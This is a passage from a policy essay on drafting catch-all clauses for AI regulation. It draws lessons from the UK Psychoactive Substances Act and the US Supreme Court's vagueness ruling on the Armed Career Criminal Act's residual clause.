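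Ministers still move drugs from the general ban to the older list, which carries heavier sentences, when there is enough evidence of harm. In England and Wales in 2017, the average prison sentence for supplying a psychoactive substance was 8 months, compared with 45 months for producing or supplying a Class A drug. According to the Home Office, this difference may give chemists a reason to keep inventing compounds, since selling an unlisted drug carries less risk.

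The two laws can also conflict. In December 2016, the government's drugs advisers recommended temporary orders for U-47,700, an opioid, and etizolam, a sedative. The minister refused because temporary orders do not make possession an offence, so they would have made it legal again to have these drugs in prison. She asked instead for advice on permanent control, which followed in June 2017. The Home Office found no evidence that the 2016 Act had slowed permanent listing, but this episode suggests that a catch-all clause can make the emergency procedure less attractive.

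### Shops, dealers and deaths

The review compared conditions before and after the Act took effect on 26 May 2016. Open sale ended almost at once. Within six months, police forces reported that 31 "head shops", which sell drug accessories, had shut down and that 332 retailers no longer sold the substances. Many had stopped before the Act took effect. Authorities in England and Wales issued only nine formal warning notices, so most of the shops stopped selling the substances without receiving one.

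Of 104 British websites that had been selling the drugs, 68 closed or stopped selling them, 17 said they were moving to other EU countries and 19 stayed active. Officials suspended seven of the 19, and only three of the rest were still running in August 2017. Sales on the dark web, where sellers and buyers are hard to trace, dipped around the time of the ban and then grew.

Street dealers took over part of the trade, especially in synthetic cannabinoids. In a household survey for England and Wales, the share of users who had last bought from a shop fell from 25 per cent in 2015/16 to 13 per cent a year later, while the share who had last bought from a stranger rose from 2 to 8 per cent. The later survey also counted nitrous oxide, so the figures are not fully comparable. It did not include prisoners or most homeless people, among whom use remained high.

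Fewer people in the general population used the drugs. The proportion of adults under 60 who had taken one in the past year fell from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent, and the review thinks that the Act probably caused much of this. Deaths moved in opposite directions:

| Deaths involving the substances | Year to April 2016 | Year to April 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Scotland | 125 | 304 |
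| Scotland, etizolam only | 100 | 259 |

The English and Welsh numbers are too small to establish a trend. Most of the Scottish deaths also involved other drugs such as heroin, and Scottish police had closed down most of the shop trade in October 2015, so it is doubtful how much the Act contributed to either change.

The Home Office concluded in its review that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a group that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, called the same review an admission of "extensive failure", because the trade had moved to dealers and new drugs kept appearing. Both are partly right, since the Act ended the sale of altered drugs as legal products but didn't stop people from selling them. A British forensic programme identified eight new substances in the year before the Act and eight in the year after.

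### Laughing gas and poppers

A broad ban with a list of exemptions gives sellers a reason to argue that their product is exempt. Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is an anaesthetic, and caterers use it to whip cream. In *R v Chapman* (2017), sellers of the gas claimed the exemption for medicines. The Court of Appeal ruled that courts must decide case by case, and that canisters were not medicines if they weren't made for medical use and the sellers meant them for recreation. In *R v Rochester* (2018), it confirmed that the gas was psychoactive.

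The rulings settled the law, but people kept using nitrous oxide. The share of adults who used it was 2.3 per cent in both 2013/14 and 2017/18. In November 2023 the government listed the gas as a Class C drug, against the advice of its own drugs advisers. The listing made recreational possession a crime and raised the maximum sentence for dealers. Supplying the gas for recreational use had already been illegal for more than seven years.

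Alkyl nitrites, sold as "poppers", were a harder case because the problem was the definition itself. They widen the blood vessels and give users a brief rush. In 2016 the government accepted its advisers' view that this affects the brain only indirectly, and that poppers therefore fell outside the Act. The judgment in *Rochester* later cast doubt on the distinction between direct and indirect effects. Shops had kept selling poppers in the belief that they were legal, though the text of the Act had not changed. A general definition can leave the legal status of even a familiar product uncertain.

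### Small sellers and cheap variants

Most AI companies are more like the British shops than like drug dealers. Most of those shops stopped selling when the law became clear. A company that sells a grid controller needs contracts, engineers and customers who can find it, while a dealer can work without a name or an address. A general standard would probably change such companies' behaviour without many prosecutions, but it would be less effective against a small biological model that someone posts anonymously.

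An altered drug is cheap to make, and so is an altered AI model if someone only fine-tunes a downloaded copy. But training a capable model from scratch is expensive, so few developers could replace a banned one every few months. Drug laws can use chemical structure because similar molecules often have similar effects. Architecture is a much worse guide to what an AI model does, since the protein-design model might share its basic architecture with a program that translates French. An Analogue Act for AI would have to rely on tests of what a system can do.

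Broad wording is more dangerous in drug law because the penalties are criminal. If a class includes harmless compounds, someone may go to prison over one of them, which is why courts require proof of what the seller knew. A regulator that licenses AI models can use delays, conditions and fines, so it can safely use a broader class if developers have a quick way to show that their system is harmless. If the legislature attached prison sentences to the same class, it would need narrower wording or strict proof of knowledge.

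The drug cases apply most directly to the vulnerability finder. Its developer could sell it "for authorised testing only", much as McFadden sold powders for the bath, but most buyers would in fact use it for that purpose. A court could not infer from the price or the product's name that the label was false. Britain's test of recklessness would work better, because it would allow honest sales but still apply to a seller who ignored clear signs that a particular customer was planning an attack.

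## The American sentencing clause struck down for vagueness

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court rejected Stephen McFadden's argument that the Analogue Act was unconstitutionally vague. Eight days later, in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down another federal catch-all clause for vagueness. Like the third draft carve-out in the first section, that clause had a short list followed by general words about risk.

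The clause was part of the Armed Career Criminal Act, which concerns people who may not own a gun because of an earlier conviction. Breaking that ban normally carried at most 10 years in prison. An offender with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offence faced at least 15 years and possibly life. A crime counted as a violent felony if the law defined it by the use or threat of force, if it was burglary, arson or extortion, or if it involved explosives. The last item on the list, which lawyers call the residual clause, covered any crime that "otherwise involves" conduct posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else.

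Under the categorical approach, which the Court adopted in 1990, judges looked only at how the law defined the earlier crime, not at what the offender had actually done. Under the residual clause, they asked whether that crime was dangerous in "the ordinary case". The name of the conviction therefore mattered a great deal. For example, a burglar who bargained his charge down to possessing burglar's tools had no burglary on his record.

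### Of the same kind

The rule of *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", narrows general words to things like the listed ones. Judges have sometimes narrowed general words much further. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), Justice Clarence Thomas described an English law that imposed death for stealing "sheep, or other cattle". The judges thought "or other cattle" too loose for a capital crime and applied the law only to sheep.

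The rule does not specify which shared feature matters. In *James v. United States* (2007), the justices had to decide whether attempted burglary was a violent felony. Alphonso James argued that an attempt was different in kind because the four listed crimes were all completed crimes. The majority replied that the listed crimes shared a danger of hurting someone, often in a confrontation. It compared attempted burglary with completed burglary, the closest listed crime, and found the risks similar. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, also read the clause in light of its examples, but he took the least dangerous listed crime as the minimum. He thought that crime was burglary and that attempted burglary was less dangerous.

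James also relied on an opposite rule, *expressio unius*, under which naming some things implies excluding others. Another part of the definition mentioned attempts to use force, while the part with the list did not mention attempts. The majority rejected this argument too, because the broad closing words showed that Congress had not meant the list to be complete. A list without such words is more open to the argument. If a carve-out for AI names only electricity grids, the developer of a controller for a city's water supply can argue that the legislature chose to leave water out.

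### Drunk driving and the search for a test

Scalia had asked in 2007 which of the four crimes drunk driving most resembled. The question reached the Supreme Court in *Begay v. United States* (2008). Larry Begay had 12 convictions for drunk driving, which becomes a felony in New Mexico on the fourth conviction. The majority accepted that the crime was extremely dangerous, citing more than 17,000 deaths in alcohol-related crashes in 2006, but held that the clause did not cover it.

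The majority reasoned that Congress would not have needed examples if it had wanted to cover every risky crime. Congress had also rejected a broader bill before choosing the list. An unlisted crime therefore had to resemble the examples in kind as well as in degree of risk, and the listed crimes typically involved "purposeful, violent, and aggressive conduct". This requirement excluded reckless polluters and sailors whose inattention causes accidents. The Ninth Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, called the method a straightforward use of *ejusdem generis*.

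Scalia agreed that Begay should win but called the new test an invention. "Otherwise" means "in a different way", so he thought the only similarity Congress required was the risk. The test would also exclude negligent homicide, even though that crime always involves a death. He was probably right about the text, though his own approach gave judges little more help. He could not tell whether drunk driving was riskier than burglary, so he resolved the doubt in Begay's favor.

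Applied to AI, a reading like the majority's would most weaken coverage of accidents. If a carve-out lists biological weapons and offensive cyber operations, a court could decide that the catch-all covers only systems that help an attacker. The catch-all would then exclude a controller that opens a dam's gates by mistake, even if the flood could kill a town's residents.

In *Chambers v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court used a statistical report to decide that failing to report to prison was not a violent felony. In *Sykes v. United States* (2011), it held that fleeing from the police in a car was a violent felony, and dismissed the key phrase from its 2008 decision as an addition to the statute.

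| Year | Earlier crime | Violent felony? | How the majority decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Attempted burglary | Yes | Compared its risk with the closest listed crime |
| 2008 | Drunk driving | No | Required similarity in kind as well as in risk |
| 2009 | Failing to report to prison | No | Relied mainly on a statistical report |
| 2011 | Fleeing the police in a car | Yes | Compared levels of risk, with statistics as support |

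The statistics in the 2011 case were unusually good, since most crimes had no comparable figures. A study of 7,737 police pursuits counted 313 injuries to officers and bystanders, or about 4.0 per 100 pursuits, compared with 3.2 per 100 burglaries and 3.3 per 100 arsons. But the crime in question also covered drivers who merely failed to stop at once, so the figures for reported pursuits may not describe its ordinary case. A regulator of AI would be worse off, because no injury rate can be calculated for engineered pandemics.

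### How the Court reached its decision in 2015

Samuel Johnson, a white supremacist who had told undercover agents of planned attacks, pleaded guilty to illegally possessing a gun. He received a 15-year sentence because the lower courts counted an old conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as a violent felony. On appeal to the Supreme Court, he challenged only that classification. After hearing the case, the justices asked both sides to return and argue whether the residual clause was constitutional.

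Scalia now wrote for a majority of six. His argument ran as follows:

1. The Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people lack fair notice, or so lacking in standards that they invite arbitrary enforcement. This includes laws that fix sentences.
2. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, and nothing told them how. Someone who tampers with a witness may offer a bribe or threaten violence. They also had to guess what would happen next, for instance whether a would-be burglar would fight or run away.
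3. Nobody knew how much risk was enough. The four examples made this harder, because a burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one by day, and an extortionist may threaten violence or write a letter about an embarrassing secret.
4. Either uncertainty might have been tolerable alone. Together they left judges guessing.
5. Nine years of cases confirmed it. The Supreme Court had used several different tests, and lower courts disagreed even about what to examine. In conspiracy cases, some considered only the act of agreeing to a crime, while others also considered the chance that the conspirators would carry it out.

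The government replied that some crimes were obviously dangerous. The majority answered that a few clear cases do not save a vague law. It cited an earlier case in which the Court struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have been unreasonable.

Scalia also limited the ruling. He did not doubt in general that legislatures may apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. The government had filed a 99-page appendix of laws with similar wording, but almost none of them paired such a standard with a confusing list. He observed that the phrase "shades of red" is clear enough alone, but not after a list that includes fire-engine red, light pink and navy blue.

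### The dissent and the later cases

Justice Samuel Alito thought the Court had caused the problem itself by relying on an ordinary case, which the statute never mentions. The statute refers to "conduct", which he would have read as the offender's real conduct, and he argued that judges should prefer any reasonable reading that saves a law. He added that disagreement among judges does not prove that a law has no meaning. In his view, a law is void for vagueness only if it is vague in every application.

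The majority rejected Alito's reading for practical reasons. The Act counts convictions, and after a guilty plea there may be no record of what happened years earlier. The government had also not asked for that reading. Thomas and Justice Anthony Kennedy, like Alito, believed that the clause was clear enough to apply, though both agreed that Johnson's sentence could not stand. Thomas pointed out that possessing a shotgun hurts nobody until the owner decides to use it. SCOTUSblog's *The Court strikes down the ACCA’s residual clause as vague* (2015) asked whether the categorical approach was the real problem. It was a large part of the problem, since the majority nearly conceded that the same words would be valid if applied to real conduct.

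The ruling removed only the catch-all, and burglary, arson, extortion and explosives remained on the list. In 2016 the justices made the decision retroactive, so people already in prison could challenge their sentences. In 2017 they refused to apply it to a similar clause in the federal sentencing guidelines, which only advise judges. They extended it to immigration law in 2018, in *Sessions v. Dimaya*, because the clause there also combined an imagined ordinary case with an unclear threshold of risk. That clause had no list of example crimes, so a clause can be too vague without a confusing list, although such a list makes the defect worse.

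In 2019 the Supreme Court struck down a third clause, on crimes committed with a gun, by five votes to four. By then the government was asking courts to judge the defendant's actual conduct, as Alito had proposed, but the majority held that the text did not permit that reading. A drafter who wants officials to judge actual conduct should therefore say so in the law, because a court might not read it in later.

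### A milder test for businesses

Most rules on AI would not carry a 15-year prison sentence. Thomas recounts that American courts struck down many vague economic laws in the early twentieth century, but that such challenges then largely stopped succeeding. In 1952 the justices upheld a rule that drivers carrying dangerous chemicals must avoid tunnels and crowded places "so far as practicable". In 1982, in a case about a shop that sold smoking accessories, they explained why businesses get less protection from vague laws. Businesses can read the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means, and a civil penalty is less severe than prison.

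A licensing rule for AI would probably benefit from this tolerance if its penalties were civil. The regulator would also have an actual system to assess, with documentation and test results, instead of an imagined typical one. But the regulator would still have to predict what people will do with the system, because a protein-design model, like the shotgun, is harmless until someone does something further with it. The justices found that the clause did not say how remote an injury could be from possession of the gun and still count. A carve-out should state whether misuse by a customer counts, and whether misuse by a thief does.

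### Wordings that repeat the mistake

Suppose the list of biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and electricity grids ends in one of these four ways. All four are illustrations.

| Closing words | What the regulator must work out | Likeness to the residual clause |
|---|---|---|
| "or any other type of AI system that presents a serious potential risk of catastrophe" | What an ordinary system of that type does, and how much risk is serious | Very close |
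| "or any other AI system with a comparable potential for catastrophe" | Which listed system to compare it with | Close on the threshold, but it concerns an actual system |
| "or any other AI system that could cause a catastrophe" | How bad and how likely the harm must be | Some, on the threshold |
| "or any other AI system whose failure or misuse could kill more than 1,000 people in one incident" | How likely the harm must be | Slight |

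Under the first wording, the regulator could classify all protein-design models together without testing each one. But the ordinary protein-design model may only improve enzymes, and judging the type by that model would exempt an exceptional one that could redesign toxins. If the regulator judged the type by the exceptional model instead, every university laboratory would need permission. Alito described the same error in sentencing, where a vicious instance of a usually mild crime might not count, while a harmless instance of a usually violent one would.

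The sentencing cases show a flaw in the second wording, which comes from the first section's draft. Its entry on electricity grids also covers the controller for a single college campus. If a court took the least dangerous listed system as the minimum, as Scalia did with burglary, any system that could cause a local power cut would count as having a "comparable potential for catastrophe". SB 1047's clause on comparable harms had the advantage of a dollar figure for some of the harms on its list.

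### Repairing the clause

The simplest repair is to state how large the harm must be. This limits officials, which reduces the risk of arbitrary enforcement, and developers can often check whether they meet the threshold. For example, the maker of a grid controller knows roughly how many people its customer supplies. The word "could" still leaves the likelihood open. A numerical probability would be of limited help, because nobody has the records to verify one for an event like a pandemic. Requiring the regulator to set out a plausible chain of events in writing would be more practical.

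Advance rulings address the problem of fair notice. Hundreds of trial judges applied the residual clause separately, and an offender learned whether it applied only at sentencing. A single regulator could tell a developer whether a rule applies before training begins. The ruling would have to bind the regulator, or developers would face the kind of reinterpretation that chip exporters complained of. The regulator should also publish the ruling and its reasons so that the next developer does not have to ask. But advance rulings do not make up for a law that lacks a standard. If the law refers only to "catastrophe", two similar developers may receive different rulings, and neither can show that the regulator was wrong.

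The examples should also be of one kind. A drafter could split the carve-out into two clauses, each with its own list:

- systems that control electricity, gas or water networks, or any other network whose failure could kill more than 1,000 people
- systems that give expert-level help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or any other weapon that could kill as many

A court applying *ejusdem generis* would then reach roughly the result the drafter wanted. The first clause covers the national grid controller, and neither clause covers the campus controller. The second clause covers the protein-design model if tests show that it gives such help.

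Similar examples make a clause clearer but also narrower. The vulnerability finder does not clearly fit either clause, because a program that proves software has flaws is not a network controller, and a court might not regard it as the same kind of weapon as a pathogen. The legislature could write a separate clause for cyberattacks. It would need another clause, one that states the magnitude of the danger and gives no examples, to cover kinds of danger it has not thought of. Developers would find that clause the hardest to apply, so they would most need advance rulings on it, and prison sentences for violating it would be the hardest to defend.
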